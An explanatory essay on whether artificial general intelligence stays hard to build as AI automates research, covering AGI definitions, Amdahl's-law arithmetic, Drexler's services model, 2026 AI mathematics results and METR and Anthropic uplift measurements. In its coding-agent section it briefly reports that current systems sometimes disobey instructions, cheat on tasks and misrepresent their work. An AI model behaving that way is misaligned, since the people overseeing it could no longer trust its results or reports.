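# Whether artificial general intelligence stays hard to build when AI tools are good at research

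## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, including work outside its training. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one, and they increasingly use their own models to do the research. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Experts disagree about whether AI that is good at research would make AGI easy to build.

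Over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, along with new proofs in complexity theory and combinatorics. Carl Franzen lists these results in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) and adds that humans still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the Riemann proof means that models will be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, sees no AGI in the same proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he points out that Alpöge, a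 mathematician at Anthropic, guided the model for months, which a general intelligence would not have needed. Both men are extrapolating from mathematics, where a computer can check every step, to kinds of work that often cannot be checked this way.

At the 2025 workshop, participants with strong views fell into two camps. The first expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced systems, while the second expected slower progress that levels off early. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the second camp could read this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and the first could blame the software around the models. Models have since improved at this. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer,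 according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This example favours the first camp, but it is weak evidence about whether models will overcome the next obstacle.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, a neural network (layers of simple units with adjustable connections) works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network's output is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the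 model broad knowledge but does not yet fit it to any particular use.

Post-training does that, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. For some tasks, the reward comes from human ratings. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the program runs. These are checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can verify with little computation. Developers then connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a memory store, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps.

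Researchers run a long series of experiments around these stages. They try out new data mixes, network designs or ways of giving rewards on a small scale, then use what works in the large final training run. Toner and colleagues divide this work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. The engineers write the code, fix the bugs, keep the experiments running and build datasets and practice environments.

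Some stages of AI development therefore need more labour than others. Pretraining mostly uses chips and data, while Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as highly labour-intensive. AI tools can quickly replace a lot of engineering work. One company employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made alone. But even when the code for an experiment takes only minutes to write, the experiment still uses chips for as long as it runs, and somebody still has to decide whether it is worth running.

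### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and quotes the book's definition, which included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. Later definitions differ on whom the system has to match, and at what.

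Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare systems with a well-educated adult instead. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10 per cent, and tested models with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now a year old. Each ability is capped at ten points, and GPT-5 already had all ten for mathematics, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not raise its mathematics score.

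Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer a profile of abilities to a single total score. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and they expect that a serious weakness in any one of them would prevent the system from doing some ordinary tasks. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Business Standard, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could do well on a test of mental abilities and still fail this standard because it needs too much supervision.

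Whether AGI already exists depends heavily on which of these definitions one adopts. Early in 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that it does. As Johnson summarises their case for the university, they first drop requirements that no individual human meets, such as perfect accuracy or mastery of every field. They then sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, expert performance in several domains, and revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. They argue that large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, have reached the first two tiers, and that we do not deny people general intelligence for missing the third. One reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because the flexible competence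 of one ordinary person is a lower standard than matching skilled people at nearly everything.

The company leaders who took up the claim in September were vaguer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" when the company launched GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, and no generally accepted test exists. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this reply as a sign that the term has turned into marketing.

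Some of the confusion comes from treating how general a system is and how good it is as one scale. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas separates them in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. On this view, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a related complaint about driving, which most teenagers learn in about 20 hours. Chen and his colleagues exclude bodily skills from general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out of their test,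 but LeCun's point is partly about how quickly a system learns, which is harder to set aside.

So the participants agree on much of what the systems do and disagree about what to call it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 2023 dispute over researchers' claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People can still ask the question without agreeing on what counts as AGI. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2020 can ask how hard it is to get from today's models to a system that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The opposite of such a system is a narrow tool, which is strong on a limited set of tasks and much weaker outside it. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and current models fall somewhere between a calculator and a versatile colleague.

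Researchers use graded measures to track movement along that range. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if the model finishes in minutes. Toner and colleagues find the measure unusually helpful for forecasts because it has risen fairly steadily. They also warn that AI tests in general contain far too few "messy" tasks, where the instructions are imprecise, other people are involved or success is hard to judge.

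The research group Epoch AI publishes a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link the tests. Genewein and colleagues consider this "benchmark stitching" a sound basis for extrapolation. But the score can only be as broad as its benchmarks, and a rising score is evidence about tasks that someone has managed to write down and mark.

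### What "technically difficult" can mean

People who call AGI technically difficult may mean that building it will take a lot more research effort, that it will take many more years, or that it requires an idea nobody has had yet. AI tools affect each of these differently.

Suppose 20 years of work remain at the old pace of research. If AI tools double the pace of all of it, AGI is 10 years away. But if a fifth of the work, 4 years, cannot go any faster, doubling the pace of the other 16 years brings the total to 4 + 8 = 12 years. Speeding up those 16 years tenfold brings it to 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 years, and no tool can bring it below 4. In general, if W years of work remain, a share f cannot go any faster, and the rest goes s times faster, the time left is W × (f + (1 − f)/s). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the slower camp at the workshop had something like it in mind.

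Every version of the example involves the same amount of research, but the versions differ in how fast it gets done and how much of it people do themselves. AGI could therefore remain very hard in terms of effort and still arrive within six years. It could also need little more research and still be years away, since a company might know exactly what to build but have to wait for the power stations and data centres it needs.

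The share f is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody knows its value and it may change. Some of the experts whose views Toner and colleagues describe expect that better systems would soon take over the steps that resist automation at first, so f would shrink as the work proceeds. Others expect the list of work to grow, as researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

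This arithmetic is hard to apply if the field lacks a necessary idea. Nobody can say whether 20 years of work remain or 2, and once someone has the idea the rest may go quickly. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, came from a 2017 paper with eight authors. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency, which lower the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, have come largely from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This is some reason to doubt that everything depends on one insight. But the measure tracks how much computation developers need to reach a level that some model has already attained, so it could not reveal an ability that present methods cannot reach with any amount of computation.

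### From Good's explosion to Drexler's services

The idea that machines might take over the work of improving machines is about as old as AI research. I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist, gave the classic argument in a 1965 essay. He argued that a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

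Good assumed that the machine had general ability from the start, so his argument doesn't address a machine that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at much else, which is closer to the present situation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that many specialised services might automate research, each doing a bounded job such as writing code or testing designs, with no general agent among them. The services could improve one another, and together they might cover as wide a range of work as an AGI would.

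The claim that AGI stays hard to build despite good research tools depends on the first premise in the list below, which is about the tools. If that premise holds, any one of the other three would leave some difficulty, and how much is largely a matter of measurement.

1. A system can be very good at AI research without having general ability. If this is false, a system that could do all of AI research would already be an AGI or close to one, and there would be little left to build.
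2. Success on research tasks need not speed up AI progress to the same degree, because a faster step helps little when the next one is waiting for a person to decide something.
3. Faster research runs into limits of its own: good ideas become harder to find, and experiments need computing power that clever tools do not supply.
4. Progress on checkable tasks need not become ability on varied, open-ended work, where results are slow, costly or ambiguous to judge.

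## Whether a system can be good at research without being generally intelligent

A system that did all of AI research would have to do the work of both research scientists and research engineers, from fixing bugs to guessing why a result looks wrong. Because no single skill covers all of this, one natural view is that AI research needs general intelligence, and that a tool able to do all of it would already be an AGI or nearly one.

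Besides being varied, research deals with what nobody knows yet, so researchers keep meeting problems that their training did not cover. Handling such problems is part of what defines AGI. Also, to make a model better at law or medicine, somebody has to set good tasks in that field and recognise a good answer. A system that knew little about most fields would struggle to write those tasks, or to tell whether the model it had trained was any better.

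This last step is weaker than it looks. Pretraining gives a model much medical knowledge even though few of the engineers who run it know any medicine, and a developer that needs better medical tasks can pay doctors to write them. The variety is also limited. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, and a system could do it well while being a poor teacher, negotiator or novelist. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is digital and has many clear measures of success, and because the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

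Novelty is a harder objection to answer for anyone who believes that narrow tools could do all of AI research. They have to show how work that is unfamiliar as a whole can break down into familiar pieces.

### Drexler's services and Karnofsky's PASTA

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the fullest attempt to show that a system can be good at research without being generally intelligent. Drexler argues for specialised services on the grounds that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. A service that builds translation software has to do that well, but it doesn't need goals of its own or an understanding of everything else. Developing new services is one more task that services can do, so the collection can keep expanding its range while people choose what they want from it. On this view, agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps, are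 one product among others "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress".

Drexler also separates learning from competence. A calculator is good at arithmetic without learning anything, and a small child can do very little despite being able to learn almost anything. In his model, most learning happens during development, when many systems pool their experience, and the finished product may hardly learn at all. So if general intelligence means the capacity to acquire new abilities, the systems could have it collectively even if no single one does.

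In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a related idea called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It means one or more AI systems that could together do all the human work needed to speed up science. Karnofsky wanted to avoid arguments about AGI because he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world. But PASTA describes a result without specifying how to achieve it. It is also very broad, since a system that did everything scientists do, from designing drugs to interpreting telescope data, would have most of the abilities that tests of general intelligence measure.

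Critics of Drexler have replied that AI did not develop as he seemed to expect. His report suggested to many readers that developers would train a separate model for each job. Developers instead turned to foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to thousands of uses. This spreads the cost of training, and what a model learns from one kind of text often helps it with another. Drexler partly answers this criticism in a chapter arguing that a system can know a great deal about the world and still stick to a bounded task, as translation software trained on open-ended text does. However, this answer partly undercuts the premise, because if every service contains a broadly knowledgeable model, the services could do a much wider range of tasks than people ask of them.

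Another objection is to Drexler's argument that general agents offer no compelling value over a good set of services. One critic answered that an agent that could earn money on its own would be worth a fortune to its owner, regardless of its effect on everyone else. Commercial development has so far supported the critic's view. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at the leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems.

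The hardest problem for the services model is probably coordinating the services. Suppose a new model does surprisingly well on a test because some of the test questions slipped into its training data. The services that prepared the data and ran the training have both done their jobs. Suspecting the error requires knowing something about both jobs and finding the result too good to be true. In a company, a senior researcher does that. Drexler could make coordination a service as well, but its task would be something like "understand the project", and it is hard to see what would limit the scope of that task.

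### From chess engines to coding agents

Existing systems differ greatly in what they can do outside their task. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, plays far better than any human but can do nothing outside chess. It could not even represent a game of draughts. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 survey of public discoveries, reports that Stockfish's developers have added about 675 points on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013. Stockfish also does no research on chess engines. People propose the changes and test them over thousands of games, and only one change to the main code credits a language model.

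Neural architecture search carries out part of AI research. In the version that Google researchers made famous in 2016, one network proposes a design for another, a computer trains the new network and measures its accuracy, and the result guides the next proposal. Its designs can match those of human experts. But people decide which building blocks it may combine, which data it uses and what it should maximise. It could hardly have invented the transformer unless somebody had already supplied the transformer's parts.

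AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is the best evidence that a narrow system can do first-rate science. Two of its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But biologists had posed the problem about half a century before AlphaFold and had spent decades determining experimentally the structures it learned from, and it cannot suggest which proteins are worth studying.

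The same company's AlphaEvolve has a much wider range. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones are changed again. Genewein and colleagues list faster ways of multiplying matrices and better chip circuits among its results, and Google has also used it to shorten the training time of its Gemini models. Its developers write that it can take on "large classes of problems at a time" without much expert supervision. This range comes from the general-purpose language model inside it. However, AlphaEvolve can only work on problems for which someone can write a scoring function.

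The engineer Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, an example that Genewein and colleagues cite. The model behind a coding agent can also explain a contract or summarise a biology paper. But it is still unreliable in ways that a good colleague is not. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

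Among the five systems compared here, from Stockfish to the coding agent, those that can do more AI research can also do more outside it. We would expect this if research needs general intelligence. But five hand-picked cases are not much evidence, and the pattern may only reflect that adapting an existing general model usually takes less work than building a specialist from nothing. Generality could be a convenient way to get research skill without being necessary for it.

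### Two imaginary systems

Suppose a perfected AlphaEvolve could improve any program that came with a score, but could not choose the score. If its users gave it the code that trains a language model and asked it to cut the time needed to reach a set accuracy, it would cut that time as far as possible. The system would be very broad, since it would also optimize chip layouts, delivery routes and weather models.

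A team that wanted to build AGI with this system would need a score for AGI. The team might try the average result on current benchmarks, and would get a program that did very well on those benchmarks but perhaps on nothing else. It could then look for better scores by checking how well each one predicted a model's usefulness in real offices. But every check would take months and depend on people's opinions, so the system could no longer try a million variations overnight. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that most scientists' work has no single number to judge it by. The problems that do have one are generally easy to check. AI researchers using this system would only have to decide what to measure, and building AGI would be about as hard as making that decision.

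Suppose a system could prove or refute any precisely stated theorem but never asked a question. That ability is also broader than it sounds, because it includes some programming. "There is a program shorter than this one that sorts every list correctly" is a theorem, and one way to prove it is to produce the program. But nobody knows how to state "this model gives good advice" as a theorem.

Mathematics would be worse off without the questions mathematicians ask. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, the maths editor of Quanta Magazine, says that mathematicians pose problems less for the answers than for the "interesting journeys" that lead to them. They find new tools and new questions on the way. Someone could feed the system every statement up to a certain length, but it would return a huge number of truths without marking the few worth knowing.

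Even a theorem about computing can fail to improve AI. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The number of operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to the power ω, and mathematicians have tried since 1969 to prove that ω is small. *How much has discovery accelerated?* gives the record as 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026. That reduction is nearly thirty times as large as the one over the previous 34 years, but nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

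### The mathematics of 2026

That result was one of hundreds. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Noga Alon calls "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. In September OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to settle a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 6 October the company released solutions to 372 long-standing problems, including 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, by a ranking that *New Math from OpenAI* cites.

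The October release provides the most evidence about range. The 372 problems run from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* reports that a single model solved them, mostly from one standard prompt and with an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution. No chess engine has done anything comparable. But OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved roughly 9 per cent. The company has not said which ones they failed, and a list of those would reveal more about what the model can and cannot do than the successes do.

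The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human direction. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settled an analogous question in an easier setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting, that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with an argument from OpenAI's release, so his part included recognising what someone else's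 new result could be used for.

An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude did without such a guide. Sumner, who works at Anthropic and is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude did not prove it, but it produced a new related result that nobody had asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is more than the imaginary theorem-prover could do. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then worked out how the result related to earlier work. *How much has discovery accelerated?* cautions that simple prompts like Sumner's can hide expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. Sumner needed no expertise to choose such a famous problem, but the caution still applies to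 training and verification.

Alpöge probably mattered a great deal, but comparing the two attempts is only a rough guide to how much, because the second came later and could build on OpenAI's October results. It is unknown whether a model could have proved the hypothesis alone in November. Marcus thinks it could not have. He compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997, which did not generalise to much else. He adds that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years.

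The comparison with Deep Blue is only half right, because Deep Blue was built to play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about tax. Lean may also matter less to discovery than Marcus suggests, since only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with a version that a computer could check. His point that few other fields allow such checks is stronger. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, accepts that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything that can be tested, including making better AI. Finding out how far such skill transfers will take evidence beyond the proof.

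The results show that the old division between narrow tools and AGI fits current systems badly. Stockfish plays only chess because its programmers built it only for that. Nobody designed the limits of a general-purpose model, which are irregular, change with every release, and are found by trying things. We learn little about such a model's value in research by calling it narrow because it fails at some ordinary task. It is more useful to ask whether AI research needs the things the model is bad at.

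### Partial and full automation

In the more ambitious version of the premise that research skill can exist without general ability, a set of narrow tools together does all of AI research. Nobody has built such a set, though it hasn't been shown to be impossible. Drexler's approach of dividing research into narrow tasks is hard to apply to noticing that two parts of a project do not fit together, and developers have mostly replaced specialised models with general ones.

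This version also gives less support than it first appears to for the claim that AGI stays hard to build. If a set of narrow tools did all of AI research, it would also do whatever research still separated us from AGI, without having to be an AGI itself. The remaining obstacles would be computing power and time, and human researchers would have little left to contribute.

The modest version of the claim is that uneven, general-purpose systems can do a large part of AI research while people do the rest, and this is already happening. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI can also help to improve AI before it can do everything. Genewein and colleagues point out that models can already help to produce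 better training data for their successors.

So the modest form of the premise holds, but it may be true only for a time. A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months does not suggest that progress is nearing a fixed limit, although the systems probably took on the easiest work first. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in general. If the remaining three-quarters of the work depends on abilities that models now lack, AGI could stay hard to build for some time, even with excellent tools. But a system that could do that work too would have overcome many of the weaknesses that now keep people from calling AI general.

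## How much AI tools raise a researcher's output

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing about a quarter of its research and development work under light supervision. This figure does not measure how much more its researchers get done. They may gain little, because somebody has to write the requests and check the results, or a lot, because AI also helps with the other three-quarters. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply the output of one researcher or engineer. Estimates from trials, surveys and counts of code range from below 1, meaning the tools slow people down, to 4.

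### From a faster task to a faster week

Most tests of AI on research work record whether an agent completed a task. This can overstate uplift, because a result can pass its test and still not be good enough to use. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an agent succeeds if the program it changed passes a set of tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the programs' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes that recent agents wrote. Feedback might have made many of them acceptable, but giving feedback takes a person's time. Benchmark problems can also be easier than real ones. METR (2026) cautioned in July that agents may solve "toy" problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

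Even a perfect result speeds up only the task it belongs to. Amdahl's law, which gave the years of work remaining before AGI, applies to a working week as well. If a share p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, gets k times faster, the whole takes (1 − p) + p/k of the old time. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI makes 32 hours of a 40-hour week's work ten times faster, then p = 0.8 and k = 10. Those 32 hours shrink to 3.2 and the other 8 stay the same, so the week's work takes 11.2 hours, a speed-up S of 3.6. Making the tool a hundred times faster than a person raises S only to 4.8, and even an infinitely fast tool limited to the same tasks would leave the other 8 hours, for a speed-up of 5. Extending the tenfold tool to half of those 8 hours raises S to 5.3.

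In this example, the unchanged work grows from 20 to 71 per cent of the researcher's time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its own staff use AI, also predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

However, the law assumes that a researcher needs the same mix of work as before. When code becomes easier to write, people write more of it. They may run useful experiments that they would once have skipped, or they may polish charts that nobody needs. Output can therefore rise by more or less than the formula predicts if p and k are based on how the researcher worked before AI. The most direct way to measure the effect is to have the same people work with and without AI.

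### Two trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers provided 246 tasks from those projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent longer.

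The developers thought that AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent, when it had slowed them down by about as much. The trial is no longer a good measure of how much AI tools help, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and the developers had only moderate experience with AI tools. It is still the main reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

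METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They described each task in advance, learned whether they could use AI for it, and recorded how long it took. Among the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the newcomers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These central estimates correspond to uplifts of only about 1.2 and 1.04.

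METR considers the experiment's estimates a poor guide to the real effect, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The experiment was therefore short of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks the estimates are probably too low.

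*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) separated out the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speed-up was 12 per cent on those tasks, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help, and that the tasks they held back would have raised the average speed-up. Nobody timed the tasks they held back, so we don't know by how much.

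METR's other problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, was that time per task was becoming a less meaningful measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, and they found it hard to say how long either had taken. As tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them and more will run several agents at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore calls the method unreliable, but it concludes that recent models do speed developers up.

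### What users of the tools report

Because its trials had run into difficulty, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about their work around March 2026. It published the results in May. The median respondent estimated that AI tripled their speed. But when METR asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between a factor of 1.4 and a factor of 2.

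People do more of the tasks that AI makes faster, so the measured speed-up can be larger than the gain in value. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Doing everything from that week without AI would take 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, which is a nearly fourfold speed-up. But without AI the person would never have built the website, and the project may be no further along because of it. METR avoids this problem in one of its value questions by asking how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement.

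The value figures are still opinions. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Respondents retrospectively put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3, but METR's first trial was finding a slowdown at about that time. The two results could both be right, because the respondents did different work from the 16 developers in the trial, but those developers had made a similar estimate and were wrong. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

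In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate of their own uplift, with a median of fourfold. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April drew on a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of how long their present tasks would take by hand, which is the same calculation that makes the website look so impressive. According to the system card, the speed-up in the company's AI progress was "well short of" a doubling and came mainly from engineering rather than research judgement.

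These two figures measure different things, so they do not directly conflict. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI tools do not multiply. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that progress grows roughly as researchers' effective labour to the power 0.55. By that rule, a fourfold uplift would speed up progress 2.1 times, which is above the card's upper limit. Either the staff overestimated their gains or labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks. Overestimation seems more likely, because people have reported larger gains in surveys than trials have measured.

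### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has also published a measure that doesn't rely on people's impressions, the amount of code each contributor merges (adds to the company's shared code) per day. In the second quarter of 2026, this was eight times as high as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, even if they help only with code.

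Kwa begins with a standard economic model called Cobb–Douglas, in which research output is the amount of code to the power β, multiplied by the amount of everything else to the power 1 − β. Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If code grows by a factor M and everything else stays constant, uplift is M^β. If researchers spent half their time on code, doubling the code multiplies output by √2, or about 1.41, and an eightfold increase multiplies it by √8, or about 2.83.

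Amdahl's law gives a lower speed-up of 1.8 with p = 0.5 and k = 8, and no value of k could raise it above 2. The two models differ in how useful extra code is. Amdahl's law assumes that a researcher needs a fixed amount of code for every hour of thinking, so any more would be useless. Kwa points out that on this assumption code output could at most have doubled, even with infinitely fast coding, because researchers would have spent the time they saved on everything else. Code output actually rose eightfold, so researchers must have found some use for the extra code, unless they wasted time producing it.

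Kwa finds that the uplift in a researcher's output changes little across a range of values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more code can make up for less of the other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, code is a poor substitute, so researchers would move their time to other work. To still produce eight times as much code, they would have to write it 23 times faster, and the hours this frees give an uplift of 2.75. At an elasticity of 3, code is a good substitute, so they would spend 95 per cent of their time on it. Writing it 4.2 times faster would then be enough to explain the eightfold rise, and the uplift is 3.07.

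The result depends more on what counts as code. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and lowers uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some code also barely matters. For example, Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's whole statistical analysis for one sanity check.

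Nate Rush, a colleague who took part in METR's first trial as a researcher, thinks these corrections could add up. If AI code is 50% longer than it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.6. The result also depends on the share of time spent on code, which Kwa sets at half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If the share was a third, uplift would be the cube root of 8, which is 2.

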